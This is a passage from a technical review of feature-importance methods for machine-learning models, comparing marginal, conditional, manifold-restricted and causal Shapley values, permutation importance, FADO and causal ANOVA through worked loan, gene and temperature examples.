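which is the marginal value function. A conditional expectation would be the wrong tool here, because seeing a high income is evidence about savings, while typing a high income into a form is not.

Setting some inputs breaks their correlation with the others but leaves the others correlated among themselves. If income is known and savings and deposits are missing, the marginal rule takes savings and deposits from the same borrower. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a cruder variant, joint-marginal, which draws each missing feature separately and so may combine one borrower's savings with another's deposits. Analysts in that study rated it the clearest of the variants, which is a little worrying because it is also the furthest from real data.

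Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, and marginal expectations are usually treated as only an approximation to them. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations in the first place. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

The conclusion follows if a score should describe how the output responds when somebody sets the inputs. But a person can also reasonably want to know what a feature's value reveals about the prediction. Someone who sees only x₂ = 1 should expect the model in the example to return about 0.8, and a score that reflects this answers that second question without making a mistake about causes. The argument also doesn't cover an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she really earned more, since her savings might then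 change too. Causal value functions are meant for that case, because they fill in missing features with the values they would have after a real intervention.

### Combinations that do not occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead keep the conditional definition, because the conditional expectation is the best guess at f(x), in terms of squared error, for someone who knows only the features in S. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model, and develop several ways to estimate the conditional distributions.

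For a linear model with coefficients βⱼ, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, however strongly the features are correlated. This seems to describe the model well, but Aas and colleagues call it wrong because it is far from the conditional value. Their experiments show that the new estimators come closer to the "true" Shapley values, but "true" there already means conditional, so we can't use the experiments to decide between conditional and marginal values.

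A better objection is that marginal filling can evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. When one feature is computed from others, the combinations can be arithmetically impossible. Suppose a bank's model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. To value the set {income, debt}, the marginal rule keeps the applicant's income of 40 and debt of 10 but takes the ratio from somebody else, say 0.6, though 10 divided by 40 is 0.25.

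Hooker and Mentch tested a model on such inputs. They drew 200 points with two features whose correlation was 0.9, made the outcome equal to x₁ plus a little noise, and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree predicted an average from one end of the data or the other, and the forest's predictions varied with x₂ as well. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into those corners, so x₂ can appear to matter even though it is irrelevant to the outcome.

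A larger simulation had ten features and 2,000 observations, and five of the features had a true coefficient of 1. When two of these five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above the other three for both random forests and neural networks, and frequently above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear models. So the error requires both correlation and a flexible model whose behaviour away from the data is more or less accidental.

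The marginal score is defensible even here, because the forest does use x₂ in the corners and the score correctly reflects this. But nobody needs predictions there, and data can't determine what they should be. Suppose two features are always equal and have mean 0. The models x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ then give identical predictions for every real case. At (1, 1) their marginal Shapley values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10), while the conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses data of the same shape to show that freely choosing a function's values away from the data can make its SHAP explanations uninformative.

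Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates on realistic cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so that SHAP's explanation makes the model look fair.

Whether unrealistic inputs matter also depends on who supplies them. An applicant who overstates her income, or a clerk who leaves out a digit, produces a combination of values that never occurs in accurate records. Marginal scores are useful to a bank that worries about either possibility.

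### The loan and gene experiments

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and support their argument with two experiments.

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value. Following each ranking in order, they replaced as many as ten features with their averages, one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. Log odds are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and in a logistic regression they are a linear function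 of the features. The predicted log odds fell much further when the changes followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

This result was inevitable because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could lower the predicted odds faster. The experiment illustrates what marginal values are for but is not independent evidence in their favour. It is also limited evidence about what applicants can do, because the data include age, which they cannot change, and the experiment measures improvement in the model's prediction, not in anyone's chance of repaying.

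Chen and colleagues' second experiment used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with each value function. A random ranking would place 4 of the 40 genes in its first 100 on average. Both rankings did better than chance, and the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one up to each position in the list.

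The likely explanation is that the lasso tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. If it keeps the wrong one, the marginal value credits only that gene, while the conditional value also credits the genes correlated with it, which may include the right one as well as genes that have no effect.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression method that tends to spread weight over correlated features. With marginal values, the elastic net recovered more true genes than the lasso had, and it performed about as well overall as the lasso with conditional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop. This weakens the case for conditional values in scientific discovery, at least for linear models. An analyst who wants to learn about genes isn't tied to one model and can choose one that doesn't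 discard useful genes.

### Should a proxy get credit?

Conditional values are also useful for features that a developer has deliberately excluded from the model. Suppose a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps the applicant's postcode, and the two are strongly associated. Ethnicity then has a marginal score of zero, but a conditional score can show that it is informative about the predictions, which someone looking for disguised discrimination would want to know.

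Chen and colleagues saw this effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal score for body mass index was zero. When they included it among the features to be explained, its conditional score was clearly non-zero, and the relative importance of the other features fell.

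Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. A marginal score ignores indirect influence of this kind and depends on how the model behaves where it had no training data. A conditional score captures indirect influence, but it needs a model of how the features are related, and its value depends on which features the analyst includes.

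The example f(x) = x₁ shows the dependence on the list. If we add a third feature that is an exact copy of x₂, the model still uses only x₁ and all predictions stay the same. But x₁ now comes first in only a third of the possible orders. It adds 1 in those orders and 0.2 in the rest, so its conditional score falls from 0.6 to 0.47. x₂ and its copy get 0.27 each, so together they have more credit than x₁, the only feature the model uses. With nine such identical features, the score of x₁ would be 0.28. The marginal scores stay at 1 for x₁ and 0 for everything else.

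Kumar and colleagues conclude that two auditors will report different scores for the same model if one lists both a sensitive attribute and a perfect proxy for it, and the other lists only the attribute.

Modeling the features is also difficult, because each set of known features has its own conditional distribution and analysts almost never know any of them. They have approximated these distributions with normal distributions, neural networks and, in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), large models pretrained on many tables of data. Errors in any of these models affect the scores.

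The bank's auditor can avoid the dilemma by comparing the average predictions for different ethnic groups. This shows directly whether they differ, and it requires neither a Shapley value nor a choice of which other features to list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also identify proxies. By contrast, a conditional score of 0.4 for an unused feature combines the strength of its association with the predictions and the number of other features that share the credit, and the reader can't separate the two.

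### Staying near the data

Several researchers have looked for a rule that sets inputs, as the marginal rule does, but avoids unrealistic combinations. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap. The "manifold" is the region Z of the input space where real cases lie. The value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

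If the intervention changes only the model's inputs, an analyst can compute the expected output by filling in the missing features from their overall distribution, discarding unrealistic combinations, and averaging the model's output over the rest. The region of realistic combinations, Z, might be the smallest region that contains 95 per cent of cases. In practice its boundary is unknown, so the analyst uses a trained classifier to judge which combinations look realistic.

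Unlike the other rules, this one guarantees that if two models never differ by more than some amount inside Z, none of their values v(S) will differ by more than that amount, however much the models differ outside Z.

The drawback is that a feature the model ignores can get credit again. In the example f(x) = x₁, suppose only x₂ = 1 is known. The 95 per cent region excludes any fill-in for x₁ below −0.54 or above 2.14. The remaining values average 0.44 instead of 0, so the scores at (1, 1) are 0.78 for x₁ and 0.22 for x₂. With a region containing 99.9 per cent of cases, they are 0.91 and 0.09. As the region grows, the scores approach the marginal ones, but the protection against odd behaviour outside the data weakens.

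Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation of 500 cases, with the same model and a correlation of 0.85. The unused feature, x₂, ranked first in none of the cases under the marginal rule, 4 per cent under ManifoldShap and more than 30 per cent under the conditional rule. Even without estimation error, the conditional rule ranks x₂ first whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 0.85x₂, which happens in 32 per cent of cases. They then made the model's output depend heavily on x₂ outside a region meant to hold 99.9 per cent of the data, leaving the model unchanged inside it. Now x₂ ranked first in over 50 per cent of cases under the marginal rule and about 10 per cent under ManifoldShap.

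They also tried the deceptive kind of model on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The classifier used only race for realistic cases and only invented columns for all others. Under the marginal rule, an invented column ranked first more often than race did. The conditional rule failed in the same way, because the invented columns were correlated with race. With ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most defendants, and an invented column never did. However, the test favoured ManifoldShap, because it used the same region that determined when the classifier switched its behaviour. A real auditor would have to guess that region.

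An analyst who knows exactly how some features are related may not need to guess a region. *RelShap* (2026) keeps the user's chosen distribution but excludes fill-ins that violate stated relations among the features. A rule that the debt ratio must equal debt divided by income would remove the impossible cases above, but not the merely improbable ones.

Similar repairs exist for permutation importance. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose three restricted alternatives, including a conditional form of model reliance. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the one that defined model reliance by unrestricted shuffling. The restricted scores measure a different quantity from the original. In the repayment example with a correlation of 0.9, shuffling income raised the squared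 error by 2. If each borrower is instead assigned the income of someone with the same deposits, the error rises by 0.38, twice the LOCO score. This removes the extrapolation, but the score now measures what income adds to the information in deposits.

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) goes furthest in avoiding artificial inputs. It defines feature attribution so that a score is valid only if it comes from unmodified data. Its method, DFAX, uses a set of real cases with the classifier's predictions and scores each feature separately. The score is the density of the feature's value among cases with the same predicted class as the case being explained, minus its density among all other cases. A value that is common in the predicted class and rare elsewhere gets a high score.

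Because DFAX never tests changes to the inputs, it can't distinguish a feature the classifier uses from one that is merely correlated with it. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" whenever x₁ is positive, with the same two features and a correlation of 0.8. At (1, 1), exact densities give x₁ a score of 0.48 and the unused x₂ a score of 0.40. DFAX also misses combinations because it looks at features one at a time. In the earlier example with two coins, each coin lands heads equally often in both predicted classes, so both score zero. Li and Ting note that the same calculation works with true labels in place of predictions, and DFAX is probably best regarded as a description of the classes, not of how the classifier separates them.

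Li and Ting hold that for most practical purposes people want to understand a model on the data it was built for. That is plausible, but artificial inputs may still be useful, because an analyst who wants to know which of two closely linked features a model uses has to separate them.

### What the report of a score must state

The name "SHAP" doesn't specify which value function was used. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, use the marginal value function by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, published the same year, calls the conditional one standard. TreeSHAP also has an older method that estimates conditional expectations from the share of training cases that reach each branch of a tree. Kumar and colleagues point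 out that the trees contain no information about features outside the model, so this method gives an unused feature no credit, even though the conditional value it is meant to estimate may well be non-zero.

The choice of background data, which supplies the replacement values, matters as much as the rule for using it. In the loan model, the marginal score of an income of 40 is −0.2 × (40 − average income). If the background data are all applicants, with an average income of 30, the applicant's income lowers her predicted risk by 2 points. If they are approved borrowers, with an average of 55, it raises the risk by 3. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore treats the background distribution as part of the quantity being estimated. Replacing the background data with a few cluster centres, a common way to save time, can also change the result. For f(x) = x² and background values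 of −1 and 1, the average output is 1, but a single centre at 0 gives 0.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report scores of this kind, though it is not an agreed standard. Four items define what is being measured: the model and the exact output, the features and how they are grouped, the reference data, and the value function. The other six are the sampling or path, the axioms that hold, the approximation error, a check that the scores depend on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting.

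The worked example uses marginal TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records to explain a credit model with 14 features. It describes the computation as exact, which is true for those 1,000 records but not for the population they came from. It also reports a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. It would be more useful to say that the ratio is computed from income, so the fill-ins pair one person's income with another person's ratio.

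A short statement can cover most of what a reader needs, such as "marginal Shapley values for the predicted log odds of default, over 14 features, relative to 1,000 applicants drawn at random from the training data". For conditional values, the analyst should also state how they estimated the conditional distributions and whether the list contains features that the model doesn't use. For manifold-restricted values, they should state how they chose the region and what share of real cases falls inside it.

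## Does a causal model of the world improve importance scores?

An applicant who wants to know what would happen if she really earned more needs a score based on how income affects savings, which requires causal knowledge about the world. Neither marginal nor conditional scores provide this. Marginal scores treat her savings as unaffected by the extra income. Conditional scores treat them as if they would change by as much as savings differ between people with different incomes, even if income isn't the reason for the difference.

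### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but change how much each order of the features counts. The ordinary Shapley value gives all orders the same weight. An asymmetric one allows any weights w(π) that are not negative and add up to 1:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it) ]

where the sum runs over all orders π. The efficiency, linearity and null-player axioms hold for any choice of weights, but symmetry fails unless the weights are equal. Frye and colleagues think symmetry is a bad requirement when one feature determines another and vice versa. The two then carry the same information, so symmetry forces them to share the credit equally, even if an analyst knows which is the cause and would rather credit that one.

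The main version gives weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are known. The analyst does not need a complete causal graph. If she knows only that age comes before education, she can require that order and leave the other features in random order.

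Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other eight features, which allows one in 495 of the possible feature orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth roughly 3 per cent of the network's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and hours worked, which normally share credit with it.

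The value function is still conditional, so only the order is causal. This hardly matters for sex, because few things could influence both a person's sex and their occupation. It may matter more for native country, because people who emigrate differ from people who stay, and some of the score may reflect who moves instead of the effect of growing up in a country.

Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. Suppose gender influences which department a student applies to, some departments are harder to get into, and the college considers this effect on admissions fair. Frye and colleagues would put department before gender, so any credit left for gender points to an influence that doesn't run through the choice of department.

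### Setting features in the world

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes, Sijben and colleagues proposed in 2020, keep all the orders and change the value function. Taufiq and colleagues write it as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the intervention changes the features themselves, so the missing features take the values they would have if somebody set the known ones in the world. If no feature affects another, v is the marginal value function. All four axioms hold in terms of v, because v is divided by the usual rule. But the analyst needs to know the effect of setting each possible subset of features, which takes much more knowledge than a rough causal order.

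The model f(x) = x₁ at the point (1, 1), with a correlation of 0.8 between the features, had marginal scores of (1, 0) and conditional scores of (0.6, 0.4). Its causal scores depend on the average value of X₁ after somebody sets X₂ to 1. If X₂ causes X₁ and nothing else links them, this average is 0.8. If X₁ causes X₂, or if a hidden variable causes both, setting X₂ does not change X₁ and the average is 0.

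| Causal graph | Average X₁ after do(X₂ = 1) | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| X₁ ← hidden cause → X₂ | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| X₂ → X₁ | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |

If X₂ causes X₁, the asymmetric values use only the order in which x₂ comes first, so x₂ adds 0.8 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.2. If a hidden variable causes both, neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric values average over both orders and equal the conditional ones. They give x₂ 40 per cent of the credit, although the model ignores x₂ and changing x₂ would not affect the feature the model uses.

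The model, the data distribution and the case are the same in every row, so an analyst could not tell which scores are right even by inspecting the whole model and collecting unlimited data of this kind.

Even with the correct graph, a causal Shapley value does not measure the effect of changing a feature. If X₂ causes X₁, raising X₂ from 0 to 1 in the world raises the prediction by 0.8 on average. Someone deciding whether to change X₂ needs to know that effect, but the causal Shapley value of x₂ is 0.4. It averages the 0.8 effect of setting x₂ first with the zero effect of setting it after x₁ is fixed.

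### The prediction or the outcome

Asymmetric and causal Shapley values both divide up a model's prediction. The do-Shapley values of Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) divide up the outcome instead:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The scores again satisfy the four axioms because they use the ordinary Shapley formula, but they now add up to E[Y | do(X = x)] − E[Y], which doesn't involve a predictive model. The analyst has to know how the features affect the outcome as well as each other.

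In the job-security example, causal Shapley and do-Shapley values differ considerably. 9 per cent of high earners default, compared with 15 per cent of all borrowers, but giving everyone a high income would leave the overall rate at 15 per cent. A model that predicts default from income alone predicts 9 per cent for a high earner, so the causal Shapley value of income is 9 − 15 = −6 points. This correctly describes how income affects the model's prediction. The do-Shapley value is 15 − 15 = 0, which is also correct, because it measures how income affects the borrower's actual risk of default.

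Taufiq and colleagues say that Heskes and colleagues want to measure contributions to the true outcome. The value function above can measure these only if f correctly predicts the results of interventions. The model in this example doesn't, even though no other model could predict default better from income.

### What the data can settle

An effect is identified if every causal model that fits the data and the analyst's assumptions gives the same value for it. The usual way to identify an effect without an experiment is to compare like with like. If Z stands for a set of recorded variables, then

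P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over the values z. This is the calculation that recovered the 15 per cent from data on job security. It works if Z accounts for all the common causes of X and Y and contains no effects of X, and if people with the same z differ in x. The first two conditions concern the causal graph, so the analyst has to justify them from knowledge of the subject.

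If a common cause is missing from the data, the error can have any size. Suppose X₂ = 0.95U + noise and X₁ = 1.37U − 0.5X₂ + noise, where U is hidden and has variance 1. With the right amounts of noise, X₁ and X₂ again have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but raising X₂ now lowers X₁. The causal Shapley values at (1, 1) become 1.25 and −0.25. Other coefficients for U can make any effect of X₂ consistent with the same correlation.

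Stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships can sometimes make up for a missing graph. When the relationships are linear, all common causes are recorded and the noise is not normally distributed, the causal direction can be inferred from the data. Predicting the effect from the cause leaves errors that are independent of the cause, while predicting the cause from the effect leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the effect but still depend on it. LiNGAM uses this asymmetry to recover the graph. With normal distributions, as in the example f(x) = x₁, the uncorrelated errors are also independent, so the asymmetry disappears.

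### Why do customers renew?

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues used simulated data so that they knew every true effect. The data described 10,000 customers whose subscriptions were up for renewal. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on eight features and computed its SHAP scores. The three features with the highest scores were the discount offered, the advertising money spent on the customer and the number of bugs reported.

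A manager who took these scores as advice would make three mistakes. The scores link bug reports and advertising to more renewals, and larger discounts to fewer. In the simulation, bug reports and advertising have no effect on renewals, and discounts increase them slightly.

The trouble with bugs and discounts comes from the customer's need for the product, which the company doesn't record. Customers who need it report more of the bugs they meet and renew more often. The sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested. In Dillon and colleagues' simulation code, the largest possible discount, 50 per cent, adds only 0.175 to the log odds of renewal, whereas an increase of one standard deviation in need adds about 1.26. The low need of the customers who get the discount hides its small benefit.

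The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot or have recently had an upgrade. Both factors increase renewals, and both are in the data. But training favoured simple solutions, so the model used advertising as a summary of the two, which is fine for prediction.

Dillon and colleagues correct the advertising estimate with double machine learning. They train one model to predict advertising from its possible causes and another to predict renewal from the same features, then test whether the two models' errors are related. If advertising had an effect, customers who got more of it than predicted should also renew more than predicted. They found no evidence of this (p = 0.85), which is consistent with the true effect of zero.

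The same procedure is unreliable for discounts. After the first two steps, both leftovers still contain the part of the customer's need that the recorded features don't predict, so the leftovers would be related even if discounts did nothing. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. To address it, the company could record need in a survey or give discounts at random to some customers.

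The state of the regional economy affects renewals and is independent of the other features and of the customer's need, so the model's scores match its true effect without any correction. Dillon and colleagues add that such features are uncommon unless the data include experiments.

The simulation also contains a mediator. Each sales call leads to an interaction with the customer, and according to the coefficients in the code, about 40 per cent of the call's effect on renewal runs through that interaction. A company deciding how many calls to make should therefore not adjust for interactions, even though including them improves prediction.

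### Learning effects from simulated worlds

Double machine learning requires the analyst to choose one feature and list its possible confounders. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate the effects of all features at once without a graph. Their target for feature i is

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / (standard deviation of Y)

The features are in standardised units, so this compares setting a feature one standard deviation above its average with setting it one below. The comparison gives the feature's effect on the outcome, without Shapley weights.

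Flaxman and colleagues generated random structural causal models, simulated a table of data from each, and calculated the true effects. They then trained a neural network to predict those effects from the table alone. Given a new table of 3 to 15 features, the network estimates each feature's effect.

The causal assumptions are now in the simulator. Flaxman and colleagues prove that an ideally trained network returns the average effect over all the simulated causal models that could have produced the table, weighted by their probability. If the effect is the same in all these models, the estimate approaches the true effect as the table grows. If it differs, the estimate may not match the effect in any of them. In the earlier example, with X₁ as the outcome, moving X₂ from −1 to 1 changes X₁ by 0, 0 or 1.6 standard deviations, depending on the graph. If the simulator produces the three graphs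 equally often, the network would return the average, 0.53.

Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on 500 new simulated datasets of each type. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects for datasets with five features.

| Method | Linear, non-normal noise | Linear, normal noise | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
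| Double machine learning | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

FADO did well, and best where the effects are identifiable in theory. But the test data, unlike real tables, came from the same kinds of simulator as the training data. The comparison also puts double machine learning at a disadvantage, because Flaxman and colleagues ran it on every column in turn and it is meant for one known treatment. The table includes SHAP to show how poorly a predictive score ranks causes, although SHAP was not designed to rank them.

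They also compared FADO with Shapley methods that received the true causal model, including its equations. On linear data, do-Shapley values had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, while causal Shapley values had only 0.59. This may be because do-Shapley values explain the outcome and causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction, although the experiment wasn't designed to isolate that cause. With hidden confounders, the correlation was 0.94 for do-Shapley values and 0.80 for FADO, so knowing the causal model still helped considerably.

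The results are weaker on real data. In a marketing experiment, a company randomly chose which customers to e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column to the data containing a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing that column could not make anyone visit the site, but FADO estimated its effect as 1.03. It estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, less than the effect measured in the experiment. In another test, with real features and simulated outcomes, they added features that were correlated with a true cause but had no effect on the outcome. FADO estimated average effects of 0.18 to 0.53 for these features, while an ordinary regression on all the features estimated almost none.

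On 124 real randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the trial results. This is a fairly easy test, because in a randomised trial the simple association between treatment and outcome is already the effect. CausalPFN, a similar network whose input specifies which column is the treatment, reached 0.96.

Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features, not for measuring effects. Its error bars can also be unreliable. On linear data with non-identifiable effects, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 39 per cent of the time.

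### When the factors are randomised

Causal ANOVA starts from experiments, where identification is easier. Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, develop estimates and confidence intervals for it. The measure asks how much a person's outcome would change if one factor, Wⱼ, were replaced by a fresh random draw W′ⱼ and the other factors stayed the same:

ξⱼ = Var( Y(Wⱼ, W₋ⱼ) − Y(W′ⱼ, W₋ⱼ) ) / ( 2 Var(Y) )

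Y(w) is the outcome a person would have if their factors had the values w. Like do-Shapley values and FADO, this definition describes the outcome and doesn't involve a model to be explained.

Zhang and Gao's two main assumptions are that the factors are randomised independently of each other and that everything else affecting a person's outcome adds the same amount whatever the factor values are. Under these assumptions, ξⱼ equals the population LOCO score divided by the variance of the outcome. Randomisation therefore gives a causal meaning to a number that an analyst might have computed anyway.

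The second assumption is needed because nobody can observe the same person under two treatments. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a treatment, and half of each group recovers. The treatment may do nothing, in which case ξ is 0, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered, in which case ξ is 1. The data are the same either way, so the experiment identifies the average effect, which is zero, but not how much the treatment changes individual outcomes.

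Zhang and Gao apply the method to a survey experiment in which 1,396 Americans each saw five pairs of invented immigrants and chose one from each pair to admit. The survey varied the immigrants' attributes at random. Plans for work after arrival explained 8.8 per cent of the variation in choices (95 per cent interval 7.5 to 10.2), and education and profession together explained 5.8 per cent. Gender explained 0.1 per cent. Neither the gender effect nor any of the three interactions they report was statistically distinguishable from zero.

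The assumption about individual outcomes is hard to reconcile with this survey, because a respondent either chooses a profile or doesn't, so an attribute can't add, say, 0.1 to everyone's choice. The figures are still good measures of how much the attributes shift the average rate of admission, in the LOCO sense, but it is less clear that they measure how often changing an attribute would have changed a given respondent's choice.

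Zhang and Gao say that the data generally do not determine these quantities when factors depend on each other, as income and savings do. A bank would need further assumptions to apply the method to its ordinary records.

### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

Recourse is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, treats it as a causal problem because a recommendation is useful only if following it has the promised effect. For example, a loan applicant can change the evidence a bank uses without becoming more likely to repay.

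Suppose the bank with the model 30 − 0.2 × income − 0.5 × savings approves anyone whose predicted risk is at most 15 per cent. The applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 has a predicted risk of 17, so the bank rejects her. She needs savings of 14 to be approved. She could borrow 4 from her brother and pay it into her account the day before she applies again. The bank would then approve her, but she would be no more likely to repay the bank, and perhaps less, since she would also owe her brother. If she instead saved the 4 by spending less each month, her chance of repaying might improve. The model's prediction is the same in both cases, because its only information about her savings is that they total 14.

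"Increase your savings by 4" is therefore correct advice for getting the loan, whichever way she does it, but not necessarily for repaying it. The bank cares about repayment, and so should an applicant who doesn't want to default. If many applicants increase their savings the first way, savings will become a worse predictor of repayment, and the bank will have to retrain its model and may withdraw the advice.

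The causal knowledge a bank needs depends on which effect it promises the applicant. It needs only f to say how the decision would change if a number on the form changed. To predict how the decision would change after a real pay rise, it must also know how income affects savings. To predict whether she will repay, it must know how income and savings affect default among people in her circumstances, since an average effect may not apply to her. König argues that goals like these need separate requirements, and that trying to define "interpretability" for all of them at once has held the field back.

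### Is the true causal model necessary?

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) makes the strongest claim for causal models. He sorts the questions people ask of explainable AI into six types: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would have differed for another input. He claims that the true structural causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering all six.

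It is easy to accept that a complete structural causal model is sufficient to answer questions about the world, because anyone who had it could calculate what they would observe, what would happen under any intervention, and what would have happened in a given case if something had been different.

The argument for necessity depends on Karimi's definition of an "accurate and complete" answer as exactly what the true causal model predicts. He then assumes that any two different causal models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions. An analyst whose model differs from the true one will therefore get at least one question wrong.

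This does not follow from the definition alone. The models Y = X + U and Y = X − U, where U is noise with a symmetric distribution, have different equations but agree on every observation, intervention and counterfactual. The assumption excludes such pairs, and the theorem then follows in one step. The theorem shows only that no wrong model answers all six questions correctly. A wrong model may still answer five of them perfectly, and most people who want an explanation are asking only one.

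Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which is also out of reach but gives researchers a standard to approximate. The comparison is only partly convincing. Researchers can tell which of two classifiers is closer to the optimum by counting their errors on new data. They often can't use ordinary data to tell which of two causal models is closer to the true one, as the three graphs for the same correlation showed, and need an experiment instead. Karimi lists this as an obstacle, but thinks researchers should work on it openly instead of producing more methods that nobody can evaluate.

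The main objection is that questions about a fixed predictor can be answered without a causal model of the world. Karimi's theorems refer to the true causal model of the process that generated the data. But he assigns questions about a predictor's architecture and weights to a second causal model, that of the predictor itself, which anyone with its code and weights already has. An analyst who was completely wrong about the economics of lending could still correctly describe how a loan model responds to a different number in the income field.

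Karimi accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on its purpose. He gives "How can I change my loan rejection?" as an example of a question about a decision. If the bank rejected the applicant because a clerk left a digit out of her income, f is enough to answer the question. If she is thinking of changing jobs, the answer depends on how the new job would affect her income and savings, which cannot be learned from f.

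## Should a variable unrelated to the outcome count as important?

A good model can depend heavily on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose an outdoor thermometer shows X₁, and a technician has worked out that it currently shows X₂ degrees too little. If Y is the true temperature, then

X₁ = Y − X₂

Let the temperature Y and the error X₂ be independent, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so 0 represents the average temperature. The best model, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, adds the error back and recovers Y exactly. X₂ alone gives no information about the temperature, but without X₂, the best prediction is X₁/2, which has an expected squared error of 0.5.

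Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable, because it lets the model remove noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model given a patient's age can adjust the blood pressure for it, and so predict the disease better. In images, lighting or weather can be suppressor variables.

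X₁ is a collider in the graph X₂ → X₁ ← Y, so knowing X₁ makes X₂ informative about Y. For example, if the thermometer (X₁) reads −1, a large error (X₂) means the day is warmer than the reading.

### The scores, step by step

Take a day when the thermometer shows −1 and the error is 1. The prediction is 0, the same as the average. These are the values of each set of known features:

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
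|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | −1 | −0.5 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

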